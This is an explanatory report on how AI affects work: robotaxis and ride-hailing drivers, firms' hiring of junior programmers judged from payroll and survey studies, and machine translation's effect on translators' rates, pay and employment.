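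Robotaxis also need people to clean, charge and repair them, and to help remotely when they get stuck. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, about four per 100 rides. If each took half an hour, which is probably an overestimate, that would be about 160 full-time jobs. An hour a day of cleaning, charging and maintenance for each of 2,100 cars would add about 370. The total is roughly one job for every eight full-time drivers whose trips the fleet could replace. The true number is higher because staff also have to be on call when nothing is going wrong, but it would have to be several times higher to make up for the lost driving work. Remote helpers also don't have to live in the city where the cars operate.

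Shanghai requires robotaxi companies to work with traditional taxi operators, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). This gives the taxi companies a share of the new business but doesn't guarantee anything to their drivers.

### What happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived

Ride-hailing drivers disrupted the taxi trade a decade ago. In *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), the economists Berger, Chen and Frey compared American cities that Uber entered at different times and estimated that taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent after it arrived. The figure from Wuhan is similar, though this may be a coincidence.

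The market as a whole grew a lot. *Transportation Technology and Gentrification* (2024) examines one-person businesses in American metropolitan areas. Five years after ride-hailing arrived, taxi and similar services had more than tripled their share of these businesses, to 3.1 percent, and of their revenue, to 1.1 percent. The average driver's business thus took in about a third as much as the average one-person business, presumably because many people drove part-time.

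When Uber expanded the market, it created work for drivers, and a taxi driver who was losing passengers to Uber could start driving for it. Robotaxis may expand the market just as much, but the new trips don't need a driver.

### Ride-hailing as fallback work

People who lose other jobs often turn to ride-hailing because they can start quickly, without an interview or much training. Reuters' *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* describes Liu Yi, one of China's 7 million ride-hailing drivers, who began driving part-time in Wuhan when construction work slowed. Many laid-off workers in China have also turned to ride-hailing, according to China Policy. The sociologist Sun Liping has argued that, for this reason, introducing robotaxis now could cause widespread unemployment.

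Robotaxis also affect workers in other occupations. A translator or programmer who loses work to AI can drive for a ride-hailing service to pay the rent during a long job search. As robotaxis spread, this driving work pays less or disappears, and people may have to take the first job they can find.

Layoffs in other industries make the effect of robotaxis harder to measure, because some laid-off workers start driving, which lowers drivers' incomes even where there are no robotaxis. Drivers can also face both pressures at once. If robotaxis take 15 percent of trips in a city with 10,000 drivers and no drivers leave, each driver loses an average of 15 percent of their work. If 500 people who have lost other jobs also start driving, the average loss is 19 percent.

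## How AI affects the hiring of junior programmers

AI seems to affect programmers mainly at the start of their careers, by reducing the number of beginners that firms hire. Counts of displaced workers miss people whom firms never hired, so economists use indirect measures, such as the number of 23-year-olds on firms' payrolls. They have good evidence that young people are falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, including programming, but they disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

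### Why AI competes with beginners

Junior programmers usually start with small, well-described tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or writing tests for existing code. These tasks rely mostly on codified knowledge, which is written down in textbooks, manuals and public code. AI models learn from this kind of text. The results are also easy to check by running the code, and METR's time horizons show that AI does best on such tasks.

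Experienced programmers rely more on tacit knowledge than junior ones do. People gain this knowledge through practice and find it hard to write down. A senior engineer may know that a customer's request would break the billing system, or why a strange piece of old code has to stay. This knowledge becomes more valuable when AI writes more of the code, because someone still has to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

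Code from junior programmers and code from AI both need a senior's review. If a senior can give ten small tasks to AI and review the results in an afternoon, juniors compete with AI for the senior's time as well as for the tasks.

AI can also help beginners by explaining unfamiliar code and answering questions at any hour. A beginner who uses it well may be able to do work that used to require several years of experience. Whether firms then hire more beginners depends partly on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper.

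### Why firms cut hiring before they cut staff

A firm that lays off a programmer loses someone who knows its systems, worries the people who stay, and may have to pay severance. If the AI then performs worse than expected, the firm has to recruit and train a replacement. Leaving a position vacant avoids most of these problems.

Hiring a beginner is also an investment, and AI makes it pay off more slowly. Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 a year, does simple work worth $80,000 and takes up $20,000 of senior colleagues' time. The firm loses $40,000 a year. If this lasts two years, and the junior then produces $30,000 a year more than they cost, the firm recovers the $80,000 loss in under three more years. Suppose AI can do the same simple work for $10,000 a year. The junior's early work is then worth only $10,000 a year to the firm, so the two-year loss rises to $220,000 and takes more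 than seven years to recover. Many programmers would have changed employers by then. The firm's existing staff are as useful as before, so it keeps them and stops hiring juniors.

### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses anonymised records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. It follows a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

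To measure exposure to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched job titles to occupations and used ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, the AI model GPT-4 rated tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. Tasks that would need extra software built on the model got half weight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and paralegals, and the least exposed includes plumbers, cleaners and construction labourers.

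Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The most exposed occupations had 19 percent fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. For every 100 young workers they had in 2022, they had 89 instead of 110. With data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent.

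About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the number of people joining and leaving firms each year has fallen since 2022 at every age and level of AI exposure. Young people's separation rate fell by a similar amount or more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The employment gap therefore opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because they pushed out young staff faster.

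A cut in hiring takes years to show up fully in employment. Suppose firms employ 100 programmers aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age, and hire all of them at 22. If they permanently cut hiring by a fifth, the group shrinks to 95 after one year and to 80 after four. The gap in the payroll data could therefore have kept widening in 2025 and 2026 even if hiring had stopped falling in 2023, so the widening alone isn't evidence that AI's effect is growing.

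### Automating and complementary use

If AI causes the gap, the gap should be largest where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, in which conversations are classified as automating or complementary. For each occupation, they calculated overall use, the automating share and the complementary share, then estimated how employment growth varied with all three together.

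Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with an automating share one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations). The gap was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. A higher complementary share made no clear difference for young workers, but employment growth was about 2 points higher with it for workers in their forties. Later data on Claude use gave similar results. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI plays a part, because interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce it.

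The measures are crude, though. The occupations with the lowest complementary shares hardly use Claude, so comparisons with them are weak evidence of how people use AI. In the early data, the occupations with high complementary shares included maintenance and repair workers. A programmer who pastes in an error message and asks for a fix counts as automating, even if they then spend an hour making the fix work with the rest of the program.

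The researchers also tested the idea of codified and tacit knowledge by having an AI model score 7,514 job titles on how much each job relies on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the share of college graduates. The instructions to the AI model also listed programming as a codified skill, so the test is partly circular.

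Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young hires show no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this could be because wages are slow to adjust in the short run. They cite research that finds this is true of new hires' wages too, although evidence from Korinek and colleagues suggests that those wages follow productivity closely. The payroll records also leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in software, so they could miss some of the change in pay. Firms may also have kept salaries steady and hired only the strongest candidates.

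### Young software developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the payroll data, reported in July 2026 that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen a lot since ChatGPT's release. Employment had fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups and grown for older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall for young developers at 20 percent. Customer service representatives show a similar split by age.

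Developers also faced problems that other exposed occupations mostly didn't. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, then slowed down in 2022 and 2023. From 2022, US tax law stopped firms from immediately deducting software development costs, which made developers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap when they left out all computer occupations, and a slightly smaller one when they left out technology firms. The technology industry's problems therefore can't explain the gap across the economy, though they may still explain much of the fall among young developers.

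### How much of the gap did AI cause?

Office workers could work from home during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the first 13 points of that decline only reversed the pandemic boom, and by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the exposed occupations were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came later. Firms that had hired too many people might have kept cutting back for a while, but more than three years is a long time for such a correction.

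Rising interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* argues that this increase, the sharpest in four decades, is the most plausible cause of young workers' difficulties. High rates make it expensive to invest in future growth, and hiring beginners is partly such an investment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In their later study, controlling for this sensitivity barely changed the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed groups.

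This reply is less convincing for programmers. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from pre-2020 data, mostly reflects goods-producing industries, and isn't specific to young workers. A software start-up that depends on investors may be much more sensitive than the measure implies. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept growing after rates had stabilised and then fallen, when hiring should have started to recover.

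Remote work is a stronger explanation for the decline in junior hiring. A beginner working from home has fewer chances to learn from colleagues, and managers may prefer people who need less help. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release and that remote work was a more likely cause. NPR also reported a New York Fed finding that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably after accounting for remote work.

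Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll data and got the opposite result. When they included both AI exposure and remote work, AI exposure predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires and remote work did not. The two teams used almost the same method, but Lambert and Schindler used data from online professional profiles and job postings, and measured seniority by role instead of age. Nobody has shown which data are more reliable. The payroll data show a gap even among occupations that people can't do from home, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

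Controlling for education weakens the result more than anything else. College graduates make up at most 35 percent of the workforce in each of the least exposed occupations, so a comparison by exposure is partly a comparison by education. Controlling for the share of graduates halved the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. In a larger sample of firms, the gap fell from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of that effect. A similar gap appears among occupations with few graduates, so education can't be the whole explanation.

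National surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data from ADP. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment grew 2 points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The gap in the payroll data was 13 points over the same period. ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average firm, and following a fixed set of firms leaves out new businesses, so some young people missing from these payrolls may be working elsewhere. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where many programmers work, with a gap of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration.

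*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government payroll records, found that early-career employment fell by 12 percent in the industries most exposed to AI, mainly through fewer hires. The decline in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release. That is early for AI to have had an effect, since only 3.7 percent of firms reported using it in September 2023, according to Employ America. Some firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but other causes probably account for much of the initial decline.

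Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept part of this argument. When they compared occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that influences a whole firm equally, the decline became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes explained at least part of the earlier decline.

The comparison within firms has also become less reliable. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, it showed a decline of about 11 percent for young workers in the most exposed group. After the researchers improved how they match jobs to occupations and extended the data, the same method showed a decline of about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12 percent, but software developers are in the most exposed group. AI's own effect on young workers is therefore probably well below 19 percent, perhaps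 half of that or less.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, more recent graduates might be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education, focusing on June to August, when new graduates start looking for work and the group's unemployment rate is usually nearly 2 percentage points higher than during the rest of the year.

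The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026), up from 6.3 percent in 2022 but down from 7.8 percent in 2024. Using difference-in-differences, Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

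This result is compatible with a 19 percent gap in exposed occupations, because the payroll gap compares occupations, and a graduate who can't get a programming job may take another one. In the payroll data, the decline in exposed occupations reduced total employment among 22 to 25-year-olds by about 6 percent, but growth in other occupations made up about two thirds of that. The remaining fall of about 2 percent over three and a half years would be easy to miss in a survey where the graduate unemployment rate moves by a point or more between summers.

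Computer science graduates seem to be moving into other kinds of work. A smaller share of them now become software engineers than a few years ago, according to a LinkedIn analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while employers in retail and health care want more people with data and AI skills. Graduates who take other jobs count as employed, though some have probably settled for a job they wanted less.

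Fairlie and Wu's analysis could also miss an effect in other ways. They compared 2026 with the four previous years, so an effect that built up gradually from 2024 would already be present in some of the comparison years. Their sample excludes people who went to graduate school because they couldn't find work. It is also small, with 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month.

The Economist analysed ten years of surveys of American graduates and found that outcomes worsened much more between 2022 and 2024 in fields exposed to AI, such as computer science, than in education or civil engineering. Computer science majors now have some of the highest unemployment rates of any graduates, alongside art history and anthropology majors, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. This may be partly because many of them chose the subject during the hiring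 boom and graduated after it ended.

According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*, the unemployment rate of graduates moved above that of all workers in about April 2022. AI could not have had much effect by then. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Class of 2026* (2026), doubts that AI is the main cause because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. This argument is reasonable for graduates in general, but it is weak evidence about programmers because 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly.

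### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that use AI with firms that don't to isolate its effect, using résumés and job postings covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment fell relative to firms that hadn't adopted AI, while senior employment continued to rise. As in the payroll data, the decline came mainly from slower hiring.

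This method controls for shocks that affect all firms equally, such as a general economic slowdown. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and a firm already planning to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt it. The method also misses firms whose staff only use a chatbot subscription, because these firms never advertise for an AI specialist.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also exaggerate the total loss of junior jobs. Suppose adopters hire ten fewer juniors, and the other firms hire those ten instead. The difference between the two groups is then 20 jobs, although the total number of junior jobs hasn't changed. The effect on the whole occupation could therefore be much smaller than the estimated difference between firms.

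Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar comparison between states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most Claude use per worker, and fell least where use was lowest. This is what we would expect if AI caused the decline, but states with many Claude users probably also have many technology firms, which were cutting back anyway.

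### Programming jobs in late 2026

Demand for programmers appears to have recovered somewhat, mainly for experienced people. Tech Times UK reported in October 2026 that US software job listings had risen by 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles. But *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) finds that demand for engineers has stalled, using data on job openings at over 9,000 technology companies worldwide and on hiring in the US. Both could be right if programming jobs are growing mostly outside the technology industry, as LinkedIn's findings about retail and health care suggest.

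Listings are also a less reliable guide to hiring than they used to be. AI makes job advertisements easier to write, and employers who use it may post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Even if all the listings are real, an increase mainly in senior roles does little to help someone looking for a first job.

### The missing cohort

Today's junior programmers would become the senior programmers of the 2030s. If firms hire fewer of them now, there will be fewer experienced programmers to hire later, and no firm can train a replacement quickly.

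The longer firms cut junior hiring, the larger the later shortage of senior programmers. Suppose it takes eight years to become a senior programmer and people then work as seniors for 20 years. If firms hire 20 percent fewer juniors for five years and then return to normal, the number of seniors reaches its lowest point after thirteen years, at 5 percent below normal, which does little damage to the industry as a whole. If firms halve junior hiring for ten years, the shortfall reaches 25 percent, which does a lot of damage. In both cases, the number of seniors starts falling eight years after the cut begins.

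Each firm has a reason to leave training to others, because after it pays to train a beginner, a competitor can hire that programmer for a slightly higher salary. In the past, juniors covered part of the cost of their training by doing simple, useful work for modest pay. The economist Luis Garicano calls the loss of this arrangement "the AI Becker problem", after Gary Becker, who argued that workers pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. If AI does the simple work, juniors have less to offer in exchange for training. They could accept even lower pay, but starting salaries don't seem to have fallen.

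Students are reacting too. The Economist reports that enrolment in computer science fell by 11 percent in 2025, and enrolment in programming by 26 percent. The decline eases competition among beginners over the next few years, but firms wanting to hire more juniors around 2029 would have fewer to choose from.

If senior programmers became scarce, their pay would rise, which would ease some of the shortage by attracting people from related occupations and leading some seniors to retire later. Beginners who learn with AI might also become senior in less than eight years, although those who let AI do the simple tasks might take longer to develop the judgement that makes seniors valuable.

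The biggest uncertainty is what AI will be able to do by the mid-2030s. If it can do most of what senior programmers do now, firms won't need the senior programmers that today's beginners would have become, and the harm falls on the people who never got to start the career. If AI keeps getting better at writing code but still needs experienced people to direct and check it, firms will have too few of those people. A firm deciding today whether to hire a beginner has to guess which will happen. Even if it expects a shortage, it can save money by not hiring, because it could later hire programmers trained by other firms.

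## How machine translation changes translators' work and pay

Machines now write the first draft of much of the text that experienced translators used to translate themselves, and the translators earn less per word for correcting it. They have done worse than experienced programmers, who have mostly kept their jobs as AI has spread, although beginning programmers have struggled to get hired.

Translators have competed with machine translation since 2006, when Google launched Google Translate. Google added a phone app in 2010. In 2017, it introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, as a tool for machine translation, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

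### How post-editing works

Most freelance translators get at least some of their work from agencies, which find the clients and pass on the texts. An agency that uses post-editing first runs the text through a machine translation system. It then sends the original and the machine's draft to a freelancer, who compares them, corrects the errors and improves the style. The agency pays by the word, at a lower rate than for a translation from scratch, because it expects the work to go faster.

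Post-editing has become the most common way to produce translations, according to Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?*, which cites a 2024 industry report. In China, about 40 percent of translation tasks are post-edited and nearly 30 percent involve no human translator, according to 樊's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026).

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes a TV subtitle translator, Petr Čermoch, whose agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in that field had cut rates per word by about half. In China, rates of 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters are now common, according to 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), which interviewed four translators. The article compares these rates with 350 to 500 yuan in earlier years, but that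 was the 2017 price of high-end work, so the typical rate has probably fallen by less.

Many translators also find the work worse. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the Financial Times that thorough post-editing is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that agencies treat the machine's draft as nearly finished, which lets them present the translator's work as minor corrections and pay less for it.

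### When hourly income rises and when it falls

A translator's hourly income is the rate per word times the number of words per hour. Suppose a translator working from scratch earns $0.10 a word and translates 400 words an hour, which makes $40. If the agency halves the rate for post-editing, the translator has to get through 800 words an hour to earn the same. In general:

speed gain needed to break even = 1 ÷ (1 − discount)

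To keep the same hourly income, a translator has to work 1.7 times as fast after a 40 percent discount and 3.3 times as fast after the 70 percent cut in Čermoch's subtitle rate. The table shows hourly income for the translator who used to earn $40 an hour.

| Discount on the word rate | 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $36 | $48 | $72 |
| 50 percent | $30 | $40 | $60 |
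| 70 percent | $18 | $24 | $36 |

How much time machine translation saves depends on the text. A product manual full of standard phrases may need few corrections, while a badly written contract may have to be translated again from scratch. If the agency applies the same discount to both, the translator gets less pay for about the same work when the machine's draft is poor.

Better machine translation doesn't always make checking faster. Drafts contain fewer errors than they used to, but experts warn in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) that the remaining ones are harder to find because the text sounds natural. Careful translators still have to read both versions in full, which limits the speed gain. Those who skim the draft can earn more per hour, at least until a client notices errors they missed.

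Even a translator who earns as much per hour as before may run short of work. Filling a 30-hour week takes 12,000 words at the old speed and 24,000 at double the speed. If clients order no more translation than before, half of those hours go unfilled.

### The effect of Google Translate on jobs

Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economists at Oxford, compared Google Translate use with the growth of translator and interpreter employment in 695 American local labour markets after the release of the Google Translate app. Use varied widely between places, and employment growth was lower where use was higher. In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that the US added about 28,000 fewer of these jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it would have without machine translation.

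Places that use Google Translate a lot may differ in other ways that affect demand for translators and interpreters. A city with many recent immigrants, for example, probably uses it more and needs more interpreters. To account for this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but doesn't affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis in cases where machine translation should have no effect. Both methods supported the original finding.

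The figure of 28,000 is less certain than the direction of the effect. The US had about 78,300 translators and interpreters in 2023, so 28,000 more would have made the occupation over a third larger. Remote work also makes it harder to compare places by how much they use machine translation. If a firm in Dallas uses Google Translate instead of paying a translator in Ohio, the software is used in Dallas but the job is lost in Ohio.

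Machine translation also reduced demand for language skills in other occupations. Areas that used it heavily had fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the effect was smaller in IT and engineering. This makes it harder for translators to change occupation, since sales and customer service jobs that need a second language are among their most natural alternatives.

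Most of this displacement was in jobs that employers never created, so it was easy to miss. In 2023, Lightcast used job advertisements to argue in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* that AI wasn't replacing translators, and Michigan Public reported in 2024 that the predicted mass loss of translator jobs had not happened.

### Employment since 2023

US employment of translators and interpreters has fallen since 2023, according to official figures. The country had 68,200 in 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator, a news site about the language industry. Employment was ahead of that pace in 2023 but fell to 75,300 in 2024 and 73,900 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*, which projects 2 percent growth by 2035, only enough to return employment to its 2024 level.

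Nearly all of the decline since 2023 seems to have been among the self-employed. They held 32 percent of the jobs in 2023, according to Slator, and 28 percent in 2025. This implies that their jobs fell from about 25,000 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. Self-employment estimates for such a small occupation are noisy, but the pattern is what we would expect if clients and agencies can cut freelance work more easily than staff.

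These figures cover both translators and interpreters. Schools, hospitals and government provide over a quarter of the jobs, and much of that work is probably interpreting, which machines have affected less. So employment of translators alone has probably fallen faster than the combined figure.

Pay has also declined relative to other occupations. The median employed translator or interpreter earned 25 percent more than the median US worker in 2016 and 18 percent more in 2025. The Financial Times reports that typical pay in the occupation is now below the average for the whole economy, which is compatible with the median figures because high earners pull the average well above the median. Neither comparison includes freelancers, whose rates have probably fallen further.

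### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Online platforms such as Upwork, where clients post short jobs and freelancers bid for them, show changes in demand faster than official statistics. Several teams have used difference-in-differences to compare kinds of freelance work that ChatGPT can do with kinds it can't.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT got about 2 percent fewer jobs on Upwork and earned about 5 percent less per month. Highly rated freelancers were not protected and may have lost more than others. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to postings for manual work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the remaining jobs were more complex and paid better. These results cover broader groups of work than translation.

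In *AI and Jobs* (2023), Qiao et al. matched freelance translators with similar freelancers in construction design, for a total sample of 2,276 people. After ChatGPT's release, the translators accepted 9 percent fewer translation jobs relative to the comparison group. Translation also became a smaller share of the jobs they took, so some may have been moving into other work.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million job postings from one large platform between January 2021 and September 2023. They sorted the postings into 116 groups by the skills clients requested, then used an AI model and their own checks to label each group as work that ChatGPT could replace, work it could help with, or work it didn't affect. Postings for replaceable skills fell by 25 percent relative to unaffected ones. Their actual number fell by only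 7 percent, and much of the gap came from growth in other work.

Postings for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent relative to unaffected work, while postings for writing companies' "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent. Across all the skills that AI could replace, the decline was concentrated in jobs lasting under three weeks. Postings for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, but few translators could move into that work without retraining.

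Demand for translation seems to have kept falling after Teutloff and colleagues' data end. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on major freelancing platforms fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This figure is a simple count, so it also reflects any general decline in online freelancing. The platforms mostly offer small, short jobs, and translators who work for agencies or have long-standing clients may have lost less.

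### Who answers the surveys

In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' association, more than a third of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, according to The Markup's *Are AI models advanced enough to translate literature?* (2025). Members of a writers' association are more likely to translate books than product manuals. People who have lost work also have more reason to respond, which raises the reported share, while those who have left the profession are rarely surveyed, which lowers it.

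*Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Gabriel Thompson, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, which provides interpreting by telephone. A majority of the 161 respondents reported high levels of burnout and too little time between calls. The union that ran the survey is trying to organise the company's interpreters, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to respond.

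Low pay in the language professions also has causes other than AI. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026), by a doctoral researcher, documents low pay and weak bargaining power among British public service interpreters, whose work the government outsources to private companies. Survey data on whether incomes have fallen can't, on their own, separate the effects of such conditions from those of AI.

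### Literature, law, medicine and interpreting

Clients are more willing to use raw machine translation when errors do little harm, as with an awkward product description, than when they are dangerous, as with a wrong drug dose. In 2023 Understanding AI reported that clients in law and medicine were still paying for human quality, although post-edited translation cost about 40 percent less.

Specializing in a subject doesn't by itself protect a translator. The translator who told the Financial Times about rates falling by half works partly on legal texts. Clients who use an agency may not know how carefully anyone checked the translation, and the agency has a reason to save money on checking. Translators who deal directly with clients seem to do better. Anna, who owns a small translation company in China, told 虎嗅网 that the company now concentrates on medical work. Its income halved when the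 pandemic stopped in-person events, but has recovered to 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, not far below the earlier level.

Book publishers still want human translators, because readers buy a novel partly for its style. Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University, says that no reputable publisher prints raw machine translation. Publishers can still use AI for the draft. Steve Anderson, who has translated a book for Nuanxed, told The Markup that Nuanxed's tools can cut the time needed to translate a book from several months to several weeks. Whether literary translators gain from this depends on how much publishers cut the fee per book, as with the word rates above.

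Interpreting is harder to automate because mistakes take effect immediately, as in driving. Most American states also require court interpreters to be certified. But some clients accept the errors. 虎嗅网 reports that AI subtitles have replaced interpreters at many small and medium-sized events in China, reducing interpreting orders by at least 20 percent.

Employers can also use AI to get more work out of interpreters without replacing them. In 2025, LanguageLine introduced AI software to schedule its staff. Sara Ramirez, who interprets Spanish for the company, told Thompson that the gap between calls during busy hours had shrunk from a few minutes to as little as 15 seconds, and that shifts disappeared from the schedule with little notice.

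### Which part of the job the machine takes

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) offer an explanation of why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. Most occupations combine expert tasks, which need training, with simpler tasks that many people could do, and each worker has to do both. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls and employment rises.

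Computers changed the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks in different ways. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

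Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They rated the expertise each task required by the words in its description, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of specialised knowledge. They then compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Pay fell, relative to other occupations, in occupations that lost expert tasks and rose in those that lost simple ones, while employment moved in the opposite direction.

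Translation looks like the inventory clerks' case. The expert part of the job was finding words that convey the meaning in another language, and machines now make the first attempt. Pay has fallen, as the theory predicts. The Financial Times reports that experienced translators are refusing post-editing work while less skilled people take it on.

Employment has also fallen, which Autor and Thompson's theory doesn't predict from lost expertise alone. One reason is that machines have taken over so much of the work. Autor and Thompson find that occupations shrink when they lose tasks overall, however much expertise those tasks require. Their model also assumes that lower prices attract enough new business to keep people employed, which may not be true of translation. Some clients now skip the human check altogether.

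It's also doubtful that post-editing needs less expertise, because a person who can't translate a sentence will struggle to notice that the machine has mistranslated it. But clients who can't read both languages can't easily tell a thorough check from a quick one, so they may not pay more for a thorough one. Translators probably earn a premium for expertise mainly where a mistake would be expensive for the client, as in medicine. In those fields, AI may lead to fewer jobs but better pay, as computers did for accounting clerks.

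Easier entry through post-editing hasn't helped beginners much. The translators in 虎嗅网's article say that newcomers used to gain experience on cheap, simple orders. Those orders now pay as little as 30 to 40 yuan per thousand characters, and clients with better-paid work choose people with years of experience. Post-editing is a poor way to start a career if it pays too little to live on and doesn't lead to better work.

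### Does cheap translation create more work for translators?

Cheap machine translation has greatly increased the amount of text that gets translated. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander. A human translator working 30 hours a week at 400 words an hour produces about 52,000 words a month, so matching that output would take about 19 million translators. Nearly all of these are words that nobody would have paid a person to translate, so they neither took work from translators nor created any for them.

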